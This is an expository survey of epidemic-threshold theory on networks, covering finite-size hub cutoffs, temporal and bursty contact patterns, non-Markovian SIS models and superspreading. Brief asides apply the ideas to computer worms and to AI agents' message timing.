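For a hub with 4,000 leaves at λ = 0.1 and no immunity, the rough formula for a star's lifetime gives a chance of about 1 in 8,800 that the infection fails to return to the hub in a given round. If the hub's immunity lasts as long as an infection on average and varies in the same way, the same reasoning gives a chance of about 1 in 9. With this immunity, the infection's lifetime on the star grows only in proportion to the number of leaves, which is too slow for distant hubs to keep reinfecting one another when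 λ is small.

Whether SIS or SIR fits a contagion therefore depends on whether a cleaned node can catch it again, and how soon. Cantwell and Moore give measles and polio as diseases that people almost never catch twice, and norovirus as one they can catch repeatedly. A computer worm can reinfect a cleaned machine if the owner leaves the security hole open, or if someone later changes the worm to use a different hole.

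## How close to zero is the threshold in a real, finite network?

In a network of N nodes, no node can have more than N − 1 contacts, so ⟨k²⟩ is finite and the critical transmissibility, T_c = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), is positive. *Infection dynamics on scale-free networks* (May and Lloyd, 2001) appeared in the same year that physicists announced the zero threshold. It found that the SIR model has no threshold in an infinite population, but that on a finite network an infection with a low enough transmission probability cannot spread. The threshold depends mainly on the size of the largest hub.

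### What limits the largest hub

In a power-law network whose smallest degree is m, the share of nodes with more than k contacts is (k/m)^(−(γ−1)). The natural cutoff is the degree that, on average, just one of the N nodes exceeds. Setting N times this share equal to 1 gives

k_max = mN^(1/(γ−1)).

Hubs of this size cannot always link at random, as Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Cut-offs and finite size effects in scale-free networks*, showed. If links form regardless of degree, the expected number of links between two nodes with degrees k and k′ is kk′/(⟨k⟩N). Two nodes normally share at most one link, so this number should not exceed 1. For two hubs of equal degree, that gives the structural cutoff:

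k_max = √(⟨k⟩N).

The natural cutoff applies when γ is above 3, because it then grows more slowly than √N. When γ is below 3, it grows faster than √N, and a network can have hubs larger than the structural cutoff only if they have fewer links to one another, and more to nodes with few contacts, than random wiring would produce. The Internet has this pattern. In many social networks, well-connected people tend to link to one another, which pushes the limit on hub size below √N.

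Limited time or capacity can also cap a hub's connections, since a person has time for only so many acquaintances and a server may accept only so many connections. Such a cap does not depend on N, so the threshold stops falling once the largest hubs reach it, but the threshold can still be low. *A monotonic relationship between the variability of the infectious period* includes a network of a million nodes with γ = 2, degrees from 2 to 954 and an average degree of about 10. The formula gives a T_c of about 0.007 for this network, compared with 0.11 if every node had ten contacts.

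### A hundredfold larger hub

In 2002, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, worked out how the threshold depends on the cutoff. They used the mean-field equations for the SIS model, in which contacts constantly reshuffle, and ran no simulations. For γ between 2 and 3 and a large k_max, they found

λ_c ≈ [(3 − γ)/((γ − 2)m)] (k_max/m)^(−(3−γ)).

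Substituting the natural cutoff turns the last factor into N^(−(3−γ)/(γ−1)). At γ = 3 the threshold is about 2/(m ln N), which falls very slowly as N grows. With m = 2, it is 0.072 for a million nodes, and halving it would take a trillion nodes. They noted that the same thresholds hold for SIR.

The case γ = 2.5 is easy to work by hand. If we treat degree as continuous, between m and k_max, the averages simplify to

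⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = √(m k_max), so T_c = 1/(√(m k_max) − 1).

With m = 2 and a largest degree of 100, the square root is 14.1 and T_c is about 0.076. With a largest degree of 10,000, the square root is 141 and T_c is about 0.007. Raising the largest degree a hundredfold lowers the threshold about tenfold, while the average degree only rises from 5.2 to 5.9. Summing over whole-number degrees instead gives thresholds of 0.087 and 0.008, so the approximation does not affect the comparison much.

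The next table gives the largest degree and T_c for networks of different sizes, again with γ = 2.5 and m = 2.

| Nodes | Natural cutoff | T_c | Structural cutoff | T_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 930 | 0.024 | 230 | 0.049 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 0.005 | 2,400 | 0.015 |
| 100 million | 430,000 | 0.001 | 24,000 | 0.005 |

The formula probably underestimates the thresholds for the natural cutoff, because it assumes random wiring, and hubs that large must link to one another less often than they would under random wiring. If every node had six contacts, T_c would be 0.2 for a network of any size.

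Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that ignoring differences in degree seriously overestimates the threshold, even in fairly small networks. They also considered a gradual cutoff, where the power law fades out exponentially around some degree. For γ = 2.5, they wrote that cutoffs of about 100 to 1,000 bring the threshold close to a tenth of its value in a network where every node has the same degree. Their formula gives about a third of that value when the cutoff is 100 times the minimum degree, and a tenth only when it is 1,000 times.

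May (2006), in *Network structure and the biology of populations*, drew a less alarming conclusion from the same mathematics. He was responding to the suggestion that HIV might be impossible to control because sexual contacts form a scale-free network. May thought the evidence for such a network was weak, and pointed out that real populations are finite and so have a threshold. He also plotted the size of an epidemic for γ = 3. An epidemic could occur below the threshold for a population that mixes equally, but the share of people infected soon became tiny, and the overall curve did not look strikingly different from the conventional one.

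May's argument about size is weaker when γ is lower. Consider T = 0.05, which is a quarter of the threshold for a network where every node has six contacts. At that value, the percolation equations give an epidemic reaching about 0.3% of nodes if γ is 3 and the average degree is 6, but 5.6% in the γ = 2.5 network with hubs of up to 10,000 contacts. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues likewise warn against neglecting a network's unevenness just because its finite size produces a threshold.

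### Possible, likely, large or lasting?

The threshold determines only whether a large outbreak is possible. A near-zero threshold does not imply that any one case is likely to start such an outbreak, that the outbreak would reach most of the network, or that it would last.

The network with hubs of up to 10,000 contacts has a threshold T_c of 0.0071. If its links are random, it needs about 17 million nodes to have hubs this large. The table shows solutions of the percolation equations for an SIR infection in which every case lasts equally long. Because of this equal duration, the share of nodes that an epidemic reaches equals the chance that one randomly chosen case starts it.

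| T | Share reached, and chance of an epidemic from a random node | Chance of an epidemic from the largest hub |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.04% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 0.15% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 5.6% | nearly 100% |

At T = 0.008, the infection is about 12% above the threshold, and a random case starts an epidemic about once in 2,300 attempts. But someone who infected 1,000 random nodes would have about a 35% chance of starting one, and someone who infected the largest hub would need only one or two attempts. Variation in how long cases last lowers these chances. If the durations are exponentially distributed, a random case at T = 0.01 starts an epidemic about 0.09% of the time, and a case at the largest hub does so about 61% of the time.

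At T = 0.008, an epidemic infects about 7,400 nodes, less than 0.1% of the network. Nodes with many contacts are much more likely to be infected. At T = 0.01, the epidemic reaches 93% of hubs with 10,000 contacts but only about one in 1,900 nodes with two contacts.

*An Exact Relationship Between Invasion Probability and Endemic Prevalence* (Wilkinson and Sharkey, 2013) proves a result for the SIS model, in which nodes can be reinfected, on a network with two-way links. The chance that an infection starting at a given node becomes established equals the chance of finding that node infected once the infection is established. For λ = 0.01, the mean-field equations predict that the largest hub is infected about 62% of the time, so an infection that starts there should have about a 62% chance of taking hold. Averaged over all starting nodes, the chance is only 0.09%.

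T doesn't determine how long an outbreak lasts, because fast and slow infections can have the same T. SIS infections tend to last longer on larger networks, as in the earlier simulations by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, but small changes in λ can matter more than network size. By the rough formula for a star, a hub with 10,000 contacts would keep an infection going on its own for less than three times the length of a single case at λ = 0.01, but for about 770 times that length at λ = 0.05.

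### Finding the threshold in a simulation

In a finite network, large outbreaks become possible gradually as T rises, rather than at one exact value. House (2014), in *Non-Markovian Stochastic Epidemics in Extremely Heterogeneous Populations*, simulated SIR outbreaks among 1,000 individuals, each starting from one case, 100,000 times per setting. When everyone had the same contact rate, the distribution of outbreak sizes changed visibly around R = 1. When contact rates followed a power law with an exponent of 2 or 3 and a maximum of 999, the change was much less distinct. House explained that the usual equations assume the largest degree is far below the population size, which was not true here.

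SIS simulations have the further problem that the infection always dies out eventually. Ferreira and colleagues got around this by storing earlier states of the simulation. Whenever the last infected node recovered, they put the network back into one of these stored states, chosen at random, and carried on. They could then measure how much the infected share ρ fluctuated over a long run, using a quantity called the susceptibility:

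χ = N(⟨ρ²⟩ − ⟨ρ⟩²)/⟨ρ⟩.

The angle brackets denote averages over time, and "susceptibility" here does not refer to susceptible nodes. Well below the threshold only a few nodes are infected, and well above it the infected share is steady. Near the threshold the share fluctuates widely relative to its average, so χ peaks, and the position of the peak is used as the threshold for that network size. Ferreira and colleagues checked this method on networks with reshuffled links, where it closely matched mean-field theory, as mentioned earlier.

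In their 2013 simulations, Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras used another method, which measures the average lifespan of outbreaks that die out before reaching half of all nodes. These outbreaks are short-lived both well below the threshold, where infection dies out quickly, and well above it, where any outbreak that survives for long reaches half the network. Their average lifespan is therefore greatest near the threshold.

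Physicists usually locate a threshold by fixing λ and tracking the infected share as the network grows. If that share settles at a positive value, λ is above the threshold. When the threshold falls towards zero as the network grows, every positive λ eventually meets this criterion. The method can then show that the limit is zero, but it cannot give the threshold for a network of 50,000 nodes, so Ferreira and colleagues needed the susceptibility peak.

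The way a threshold is defined can also exaggerate how much it falls as networks grow. In *Thresholds for Epidemic Outbreaks in Finite Scale-Free Networks*, Hwang, Boccaletti and colleagues (2005) simulated SIS infections on networks of 5,000 to 100,000 nodes with an average degree of about 8. The threshold fell with network size both for γ near 3 and for γ near 4, although ⟨k²⟩ had already stopped growing in the second case. This fits the later finding that reinfection between hubs removes the SIS threshold for every γ. But Hwang and colleagues aimed to define the threshold as the λ at which about 100 nodes stay infected. A hundred nodes are a smaller share of a larger network, so the measured threshold would fall somewhat even if the true one did not change. The threshold fell much more slowly on highly clustered networks with long paths between nodes, until they rewired a tenth of the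 links at random.

Ferreira and colleagues' results for γ = 3.5 depended on network size. On smaller networks, χ had a single peak near the mean-field threshold, which stays positive as the network grows. A second peak appeared only on the largest networks, at a lower λ where the largest hub could keep the infection going. Simulations on the smaller networks alone would therefore have suggested a positive threshold. Even the networks of several million nodes were too small to check the theory's prediction for this case in detail.

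No measurement of a single network, however precise, can show that the threshold is exactly zero. Suppose someone maps a network of 1,900 nodes with γ = 2.5 and a largest degree of 100. The largest degree may be 100 because the network is still small, or because no node can handle more than 100 contacts. The map would look the same either way, and T_c would be about 0.076. If the network grew to 17 million nodes, T_c would fall to about 0.007 in the first case and stay at about 0.076 in the second.

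## What do bursts and the order of contacts change?

A map of a contact network usually shows who had contact with whom, but not when. A node can pass on an infection only through contacts that happen while it is infected, so the order and spacing of contacts can both change the epidemic threshold.

### Time-respecting paths

*Simulated Epidemics in an Empirical Spatiotemporal Network of 50,185 Sexual Contacts* (Rocha, Liljeros and Holme, 2011) gives an example with three people. B meets C before A meets B, so nothing can pass from A to C through B. A static map shows the links A–B and B–C, so C appears reachable from A.

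A time-respecting path is a chain of contacts in which each contact happens after the previous one. Such a path can run in only one direction even when every contact is mutual. For example, if B meets C first and A later, C can infect A through B, but A cannot infect C through B.

The error grows with the number of links in the chain. Suppose the two ends of each link meet only once, at an independent random time. The contacts along a chain then fall in the right order with probability 1/2 for two links, 1/6 for three and 1/120 for five. Recovery rules out more paths, since each contact must also happen before the infected end recovers. The order matters much less if the same pairs meet every day and a case lasts a month.

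### Hubs that appear only over time

Perra, Gonçalves and colleagues (2012), in *Activity driven modeling of time varying networks*, studied people who wrote physics papers together, Twitter users who exchanged messages, and actors who appeared together. The number of contacts per person depended on how long the researchers counted, and large hubs emerged only over long periods, but the distribution of activity (each person's share of all interactions) hardly changed with the length of the period.

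Their model therefore gives each node an activity a, the rate at which it starts contacts. An active node links to m others at random, and all links disappear before the next step. Let p be the chance that a contact transmits the infection, ρ the share of nodes infected, and ω the total activity of infected nodes divided by the number of nodes. While infections are rare,

dρ/dt = −μρ + pm⟨a⟩ρ + pmω

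dω/dt = −μω + pm⟨a²⟩ρ + pm⟨a⟩ω.

In the first equation, the term with ⟨a⟩ counts healthy nodes that contact an infected one, and the last term counts infected nodes that contact a healthy one. The second equation weights each new case by its activity. Together they give a growth rate of pm(⟨a⟩ + √⟨a²⟩) − μ. A node takes part in 2m⟨a⟩ contacts per unit of time on average, because every contact has two ends. If β counts transmissions per node rather than per link, it equals 2pm⟨a⟩, and the infection persists if

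β/μ > 2⟨a⟩/(⟨a⟩ + √⟨a²⟩).

If all nodes are equally active, the threshold is 1. Uneven activity lowers it, but the threshold depends on the mean squared activity ⟨a²⟩ only through its square root. A very active node catches and passes on the infection quickly, but it contacts nodes at random, and most of those are not very active. The infection therefore gains from high activity only on every second step, as it does on a star network. The threshold still vanishes if ⟨a²⟩ grows without limit while the mean activity ⟨a⟩ stays finite, but cutting it tenfold takes roughly a hundredfold rise in ⟨a²⟩.

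Perra and colleagues simulated a million nodes whose activities followed a power law with an exponent of 2.1 over a thousandfold range. Their formula gives a threshold of 0.36. Adding up the contacts over time and using the resulting degrees in the mean-field formula would give about 0.17. They also simulated the infection on static networks that combined 20 or 40 time steps, which gave misleading results for both the threshold and the number of infections. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that the threshold on such networks falls as the combined period gets longer. A researcher who records contacts for longer could therefore find a lower threshold even if the infection and the population have not changed.

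Starnini and Pastor-Satorras (2013), in *Temporal percolation in activity driven networks*, calculated how long contacts must accumulate on the same kind of network before a giant component appears. They showed that an SIR epidemic corresponds to percolation on the contacts accumulated up to a time set by the epidemic's spreading rate.

### A threshold for any sequence of contacts

Valdano, Ferreri and colleagues (2014), in *Analytical computation of the epidemic threshold on temporal networks*, found a way to estimate the SIS threshold from any record of contacts. They divide the record into n snapshots with adjacency matrices A₁ to Aₙ. In each step, an infected node transmits to each current contact with probability β and recovers with probability μ. While infections are rare, step t multiplies the nodes' infection probabilities by the matrix (1 − μ)I + βA_t, where I is the identity matrix.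 Over the whole record, the multiplier is

P = [(1 − μ)I + βAₙ] … [(1 − μ)I + βA₁].

The infection grows if the largest eigenvalue of P exceeds 1. P is called the infection propagator, a name that appears in the title of *Infection propagator approach to compute epidemic thresholds on temporal networks* (2015), a follow-up on immunity and coarse time records. Because the product of matrices depends on their order, P counts only time-respecting paths. If the network never changes, the condition reduces to the spectral threshold, β/μ = 1/Λ₁. If the infection is much slower than the changes in the network, only the average of the snapshots matters, not their order.

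Suppose B and C meet on odd days, A and B meet on even days, and an infected person has a 50% chance of recovering each day. The largest eigenvalue of P reaches 1 at β = 0.87, which is the epidemic threshold. Averaging the two snapshots gives a threshold of 0.71, and assuming both pairs meet every day gives 0.35. Three people are too few for an epidemic, but the same calculation works for thousands.

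Valdano and colleagues tested the method on three artificial networks and on contact records from a conference, a high school, and sex workers and their clients. Its predictions agreed well with simulations. Like the spectral threshold, its estimate tends to be too low. The method also assumes that the record repeats forever, so the first contacts follow the last ones, which can create paths that never existed. The estimates stabilized as the records grew longer, but in the school they fluctuated as the number of contacts changed over the day.

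### The waiting-time paradox

Contacts often come in bursts with long gaps between them. A node infected at a random moment is likely to be in a long gap, because long gaps take up more of the time. This is called the waiting-time paradox, and the same sampling effect makes a random link likely to lead to a hub. If g is the length of a gap, the average wait for the next contact is ⟨g²⟩/(2⟨g⟩).

Suppose a link has one contact per day on average, every contact transmits the infection, and a case lasts two days. The transmissibility T is then the chance that the next contact comes within two days.

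| Gaps between contacts | Average wait | T |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 day | 0.5 days | 1 |
| Random, averaging 1 day | 1 day | 0.86 |
| 0.1 days (90%) or 9.1 days (10%) | 4.1 days | 0.29 |

With random timing, T is 1 − e^(−2), or about 0.86. In the bursty case, short gaps make up 9% of the time, and a node infected during one is certain to transmit. Long gaps make up the other 91%, and a node infected during one has its next contact within two days with probability 2/9.1. T is therefore 0.09 + 0.91 × 2/9.1 = 0.29. On a random network where every node has four contacts, T_c is 1/3, so the infection could cause an epidemic with random timing but not with these bursts.

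Heavier tails lengthen the wait further. When the gaps between contacts follow a power law whose exponent falls towards 2, the wait becomes so long that only an infection from which nodes never recover can spread.

The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that a single contact is usually enough to transmit, so the other contacts in a burst are wasted. If each contact transmits with a probability of only 1%, T is 0.020 with random timing and 0.019 with bursts, because an infection includes two contacts on average either way.

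The other assumption is that the infection arrives at a random moment. If it arrives just as a gap begins, perhaps because an incoming message prompts the node to write to others, the next contact comes after 0.1 days with probability 0.9. T is then 0.9, slightly higher than with random timing. So it could matter whether an AI agent wakes on a schedule or whenever a message arrives.

### Slow spread by email and phone

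Long gaps between emails offer another explanation for why computer viruses survived so long. In *Impact of non-Poisson activity patterns on spreading processes*, Vazquez, Rácz and colleagues studied the emails of 3,188 university users and 1.7 million customers of a commercial provider. The average gap between a user's emails was 0.86 days at the university and 4.9 days at the provider. But among the longest gaps, longer ones became rarer much more slowly, with a characteristic time of 25 days at the university and nine months at the provider. In their model, where nobody recovers, new infections die away at the same slow rate. They simulated a worm on the university data and found that new infections had a decay time of about 21 days, whereas random timing would predict about one day. Reports of six real worms declined over 11 to 14 months, close to the nine months that the commercial data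 suggested.

This explanation doesn't require a scale-free network or reinfection, but it assumes that people receive emails at random moments relative to when they send them. Iribarren and Moro (2009) disputed this assumption in *Impact of Human Activity Patterns on the Dynamics of Information Diffusion*. In the university data, the waiting-time formula gives an average delay of about six days between receiving an email and sending one, but the delay measured directly was about 2.5 hours.

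Iribarren and Moro instead tracked a single message. They rewarded subscribers to a newsletter in 11 European countries for recommending it, and the message reached 31,183 people. About 9% of those who received a recommendation passed it on, to three people on average, so R was 0.26. People who forwarded it took 1.5 days on average, but some took as long as 69. With this R and 10,000 starting points, the spread would end after 17 days if response times were exponentially distributed, but would last about a year if they varied as much as those in the experiment.

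Above the threshold, the same variation in response times speeds up the spread. Quick responders produce several new generations while slow ones are still waiting, so the early growth rate can be ten times as high. Below the threshold, the quick chains soon die out and the slow responders keep the message circulating. The threshold stays at R = 1 because everyone who forwards the message counts equally towards R, however long they take. Variable delays change R only if there is a deadline, such as recovery.

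*Small But Slow World* (Karsai, Kivelä and colleagues, 2010) separates the effect of bursts from that of other features of real contacts, using 306 million calls among 4.6 million phone users. In its simulation, an infection passed along every call, no one recovered, and reaching everyone took several hundred days. Shuffling the times of the calls broke up the bursts but preserved who called whom and how often, and the infection then spread faster. Bursts slowed the infection more than did the tendency of people who often call each other to belong to the same community. The daily rhythm of calls had almost no effect.

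Miritello, Moro and Lara (2010), in *The dynamical strength of social ties in information spreading*, added recovery by simulating SIR outbreaks with a two-day infectious period on 9 billion calls among 20 million phone numbers. Outbreaks were smaller than with shuffled call times when each call was very likely to transmit, but larger when transmission was unlikely. Calls came in bursts separated by long gaps, but receiving a call also tended to prompt calls to others, so an infected person made more calls within the two days than random timing would predict. At low transmission probabilities, these extra calls mattered more than the gaps. The threshold appeared at almost the same probability in the real and shuffled data, though Miritello and colleagues did not measure it precisely.

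### Faster spread through sexual contacts

Rocha and colleagues found that bursts had the opposite effect in six years of posts on a Brazilian web forum, where clients reported encounters with escorts. They simulated an infection from which no one recovers over 800-day periods. When every encounter transmitted the infection, it reached more than 60% of people, compared with fewer than 50% when they shuffled the dates of the encounters.

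People in this network were active for a while and then left. The average time between a person's first and last encounters was 171 days, but shuffling the dates increased it to 338 days. In the real data, someone who caught the infection was probably in an active period and would have more encounters soon. With shuffled dates, the same number of encounters was spread over a longer time, so more of them happened before the infection arrived or after the 800 days ended.

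The infection spread faster, but its threshold was not low. Rocha and colleagues estimated that an outbreak needed a transmission probability of about 0.19 per encounter, by extending a straight line through the outbreak sizes down to zero. The formula ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ gave 0.043 for the same network. The comparison is rough, because the formula describes an SIS infection and counts every partner as available in each time step, whereas most of these pairs met only once. Still, it shows that a threshold calculated from a static network can be far too low, even when bursts help an infection spread.

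Bursts therefore tend to hinder an infection that arrives at random moments, transmits easily and has little time before recovery. They help the infection spread if it tends to arrive during an active period, or if R is already above 1 and quick contacts drive the growth. Studies of the same contacts can reach different conclusions depending on whether they measure early speed, final size or the threshold.

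### Irregular attempts in the SIS model

Most SIS models assume that the time an infected node takes to infect a neighbour is exponentially distributed. Van Mieghem and van de Bovenkamp (2013) found that other distributions with the same average time can change the threshold dramatically (*Non-Markovian Infection Spread Dramatically Alters the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Epidemic Threshold in Networks*). "Non-Markovian" means that what happens next depends on the past as well as the current state, for example on how long a node has been infected.

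*Susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on networks with general infection and cure times* shows that the average number of infection attempts during a case is a more natural parameter than λ. Replacing λ with this number in the spectral threshold gives the condition that the infection persists when the average number of attempts per link exceeds 1/Λ₁.

Suppose cases last two days on average and end at a constant rate, and the first gap begins when a node catches the infection. If gaps average one day, a case produces an average of two attempts with random timing, 1.5 with regular gaps, and 6 with the bursty gaps from the earlier example. Here bursts help the infection persist because 90% of cases begin with a short gap.

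Regular attempts can raise the threshold much further when λ is small, because few cases last until the first attempt. If attempts come at fixed intervals of 1/β, the condition becomes λ > 1/ln(1 + Λ₁). For the star with 400 leaves, where Λ₁ is 20, the estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.33. The threshold still tends to zero as Λ₁ grows, but slowly. At Λ₁ = 200, it is 0.19 rather than 0.005.

The choice of partner can also depend on past contacts. *Non-Markovian epidemic spreading on temporal networks* (2023) cites models in which this memory raises the SIR threshold but lowers the SIS one, probably because repeated contact with the same partners has no effect once they are immune in SIR, but can reinfect them in SIS. The paper also finds cases where an SIS infection with irregular timing on a changing network settles at the same level as an ordinary SIS infection on a static network, once the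 infection rate is adjusted.

Recovery times are often not exponential either. *Large deviations in non-Markovian stochastic epidemics* (2025) notes that log-normal, gamma or Weibull distributions describe real infectious periods better. Cantwell and Moore therefore suggest adding states to the model. If an infection must pass through several stages before it ends, very short infections become rare, so an infected node is more likely to have time for at least one contact.

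## How much does it matter that a few cases cause most infections?

The reproduction number R is an average, so very different outbreaks can have the same R. If R is 1.5, every case might cause one or two new ones, or 49 cases out of 50 might cause none while the other one causes 75. The offspring distribution gives the probability that a case causes zero, one, two or more new cases. Epidemiologists call it superspreading when a small share of cases causes most infections.

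For a given R, superspreading makes any single introduction more likely to die out, but the epidemic threshold stays at R = 1. Superspreading may also change how contagious an infection must be per contact to reach that threshold, depending on why some cases infect so many others.

### The dispersion parameter

Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, analysed contact-tracing data from eight directly transmitted diseases, including SARS and smallpox. In their model, each case has its own expected number of new infections, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean R, and the actual number varies around it by chance. This gives a negative binomial offspring distribution with variance

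R + R²/D,

where D is the dispersion parameter. (Epidemiologists usually write it as k, which already stands for degree here.) A smaller D means more variation. When D is very large, all cases have the same expected number and the distribution is Poisson. D = 1 corresponds to the standard SIR model among equal mixers, where the only variation is in how long cases last.

For SARS, the estimated average number of new infections per case, R, was 1.63, and the estimated dispersion parameter, D, was 0.16. With those values, 73% of cases would be expected to cause fewer than one new infection each, and 6% would be expected to cause more than eight. The most infectious fifth of cases would cause about 88% of transmission.

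Estimates for COVID-19 are similar but vary widely. Early in the pandemic, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* compared imported and local cases across countries and put D at about 0.1, with roughly 10% of cases causing 80% of infections. *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2* later pooled 9,591 traced cases from 259 studies. Two thirds of the cases infected nobody, and 3% infected more than five people. The fitted D was 0.27, which implies that 17% of cases cause 80% of infections. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* reports that published values of D range from 0.01 to 0.72.

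Some of this scatter comes from how researchers handle incomplete records. A case at the end of a recorded chain may have infected nobody, or researchers may not have traced its contacts. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* found that leaving out such cases made estimates of D about ten times higher and raised the median for SARS to 0.87. Leaving them out probably overcorrects, since many of them really did infect nobody.

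### Most introductions fail

Let w_n be the probability that a case causes n new ones. An outbreak that starts from one case dies out only if every chain started by its new cases dies out, so the extinction probability x satisfies

x = Σ w_n xⁿ.

For the negative binomial distribution, this becomes

x = [1 + (R/D)(1 − x)]^(−D).

If R is above 1, the smaller of the two solutions is the extinction probability. At R = 1.5, it is about 0.42 for a Poisson distribution, 0.67 for D = 1 and 0.90 for D = 0.16. Extinction is more likely at D = 0.16 than under the Poisson distribution mainly because 69% of cases infect nobody, compared with 22%.

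When a few cases cause most infections, the outbreaks that survive are larger. After n generations, the average number of new cases over all introductions is Rⁿ, whatever D is. So if one introduction in ten survives instead of nearly six in ten, the surviving outbreaks must on average be almost six times as large at the same stage. The first case in a surviving outbreak infects an average of 8.7 others when D is 0.16, compared with 2.1 under the Poisson distribution. This gives the outbreak a head start, but once there are many cases, both kinds of outbreak grow by a factor of about 1.5 per generation.

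### Infectiousness, susceptibility and degree

A case may infect many others because it is unusually infectious or because it has many contacts. In the second case, it was also more likely to catch the infection. El Khalifi (2026), in *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models*, uses a formula that separates these effects in a population that mixes at random. Let s be a member's susceptibility and c its infectiousness, both scaled to average 1, and let M be the average number of new cases that a randomly chosen member would cause if infected. Early cases are disproportionately members with a high s, so

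R = M⟨sc⟩.

If s and c are independent, ⟨sc⟩ is 1 and the threshold is M = 1. As on fixed links, the threshold is lower if members who catch the infection easily also pass it on easily, because ⟨sc⟩ then exceeds 1.

A node's degree has this effect. When contacts are constantly reshuffled, s and c both equal k/⟨k⟩ and M equals λ⟨k⟩, which gives the mean-field threshold again. In the earlier network of 90 nodes with 2 contacts each and 10 hubs with 22 each, ⟨sc⟩ is 3.25.

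For each kind of variation in the next table, a tenth of the population has 5.5 times the average value and the rest have half the average. M is 1.5 throughout, and all cases last equally long.

| What varies | R | Chance that a random case starts an epidemic | Share infected in an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 58% | 58% |
| Infectiousness only | 1.5 | 22% | 58% |
| Susceptibility only | 1.5 | 58% | 22% |
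| Both together, as with degree | 4.9 | 48% | 48% |

Uneven infectiousness makes epidemics less likely but no smaller, as varying infectious periods did on fixed links. Uneven susceptibility makes epidemics smaller, because the members who catch the infection easily are soon infected. It doesn't change the chance of an epidemic, since early cases are as infectious as any others. If M were 0.8, an epidemic would be impossible in the first three rows, but one in the last row would infect about 29% of the population.

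The last row also shows that a high R need not mean a large epidemic. R is more than three times as high as in the first row, yet fewer members are infected, because most of the population has few contacts. If the infection were less contagious, so that R was again 1.5, the epidemic would infect only about 14%. Uneven contacts can therefore make an epidemic larger or smaller than equal contacts would, depending on what the comparison holds fixed. El Khalifi keeps M fixed and shows that a little variation in susceptibility increases the final size if more susceptible members are also more infectious. An earlier analysis kept R fixed and found that variation always reduced the size.

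The same choice explains a seemingly paradoxical result in Tuschhoff and Kennedy's *Heterogeneity in and correlation between host transmissibility and susceptibility* (2025). They simulated outbreaks among 1,000 individuals and often saw major epidemics even with a reproduction number of 0.8. This number was M, the average for a randomly chosen individual, and El Khalifi points out that R can exceed 1 when M does not. Tuschhoff and Kennedy also showed that a strong positive correlation between susceptibility and infectiousness could reproduce the rapid rise and fall of mpox in New York City in 2022, though a good fit doesn't rule out other explanations.

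The correlation can also be negative. Front-line workers may be heavily exposed to a disease but monitored so closely that they are isolated before they infect many others. ⟨sc⟩ is then below 1, and the infection has to be more contagious to spread. AI agents that read from many sources but can write to very few would have a similar effect.

Kuylen, Torneri and colleagues (2022), in *Different forms of superspreading lead to different outcomes*, compared uneven infectiousness with uneven contacts in a detailed simulation of COVID-19 in Belgium, with 200 runs per setting and a reproduction number of about 3. The share of outbreaks that died out early rose from 12.5% when everyone was equally infectious to 72% with the most uneven infectiousness. Making contacts more uneven hardly changed this share, but it made the surviving outbreaks peak earlier and higher, and reduced their size much more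 than uneven infectiousness did. The terms of the comparison were not quite equal, because contacts varied only at work and in the wider community, and the same parameter setting produced less superspreading through contacts than through infectiousness.

### How far variation can lower the chance

Miller calculated how much these effects can matter on a random network with fixed links. For a given average transmissibility T, an epidemic is most likely when all nodes are equally infectious. It is least likely in the most unequal case, where a share T of nodes would infect all their contacts and the rest would infect none. His equations imply that an epidemic is T times as likely in the most unequal case as in the equal one. On a random network with an average of four contacts and T = 0.5, the chance that a random infected node starts an epidemic therefore ranges from about 40% in the most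 unequal case to about 80% in the equal one. If all nodes are equally susceptible, an epidemic infects about 80% of them however unequal their infectiousness is.

The same bounds apply to the size of an epidemic when susceptibility varies. The epidemic is largest when all nodes are equally susceptible, and smallest when a share T of nodes is certain to catch the infection from any infected contact and the rest are immune. According to *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks* (2008), infectiousness must be uniform if susceptibility is as unequal as possible.

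Partial defences that reduce R equally can differ in how often they prevent an epidemic. Suppose R is 3 with a Poisson offspring distribution, and a defence can either halve everyone's infectiousness or remove it completely in a random half of the population. Either way, R falls to 1.5 and an epidemic would infect 58% of the population. But a random case starts an epidemic 58% of the time if everyone's infectiousness is halved, and 29% of the time if half the population can't infect anyone. Miller concluded that, for the same reduction in average transmissibility, finding and isolating infected individuals does more to prevent an epidemic, while protecting some individuals completely does more to limit its size.

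### Predicting size from the whole distribution

Hébert-Dufresne, Althouse and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond R0* that forecasts of an epidemic's size should use the whole offspring distribution. They adapted the percolation equations to track actual transmissions instead of contacts, so G₀ describes how many others the first case infects and G₁ describes how many each later case infects.

An infection with a lower R can then cause a larger epidemic. They list R = 1.32 and D = 8.1 for influenza in Italy in 2009, and R = 1.63 and D = 0.16 for SARS. In the simplest version of their method, where the first case is like any other, influenza is predicted to infect 40% of the population and SARS 12%. The classic formula, z = 1 − e^(−Rz), assumes that everyone mixes equally and gives 44% for influenza and 66% for SARS.

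Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues compared the two methods with reported sizes for six outbreaks. The classic formula consistently predicted too many infections, while the ranges from their own method agreed with the reports. The test was fairly weak, because R, D and the reported size often came from different populations, and control measures or changes in behaviour could also have kept outbreaks small. For COVID-19, the reported share of people infected was about 14% in a school but 86% on a fishing vessel, where people mixed much more evenly. They took this as evidence that the offspring distribution depends on the population and setting as much as on the disease.

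The method also assumes that transmission links work in both directions, so a case that would infect many others is also easy to infect. If cases differ only in infectiousness and the population mixes at random, the classic formula gives the right epidemic size, however small D is. The offspring distribution then affects only the chance of an epidemic. The dispersion parameter alone is therefore not enough to determine which formula to use.

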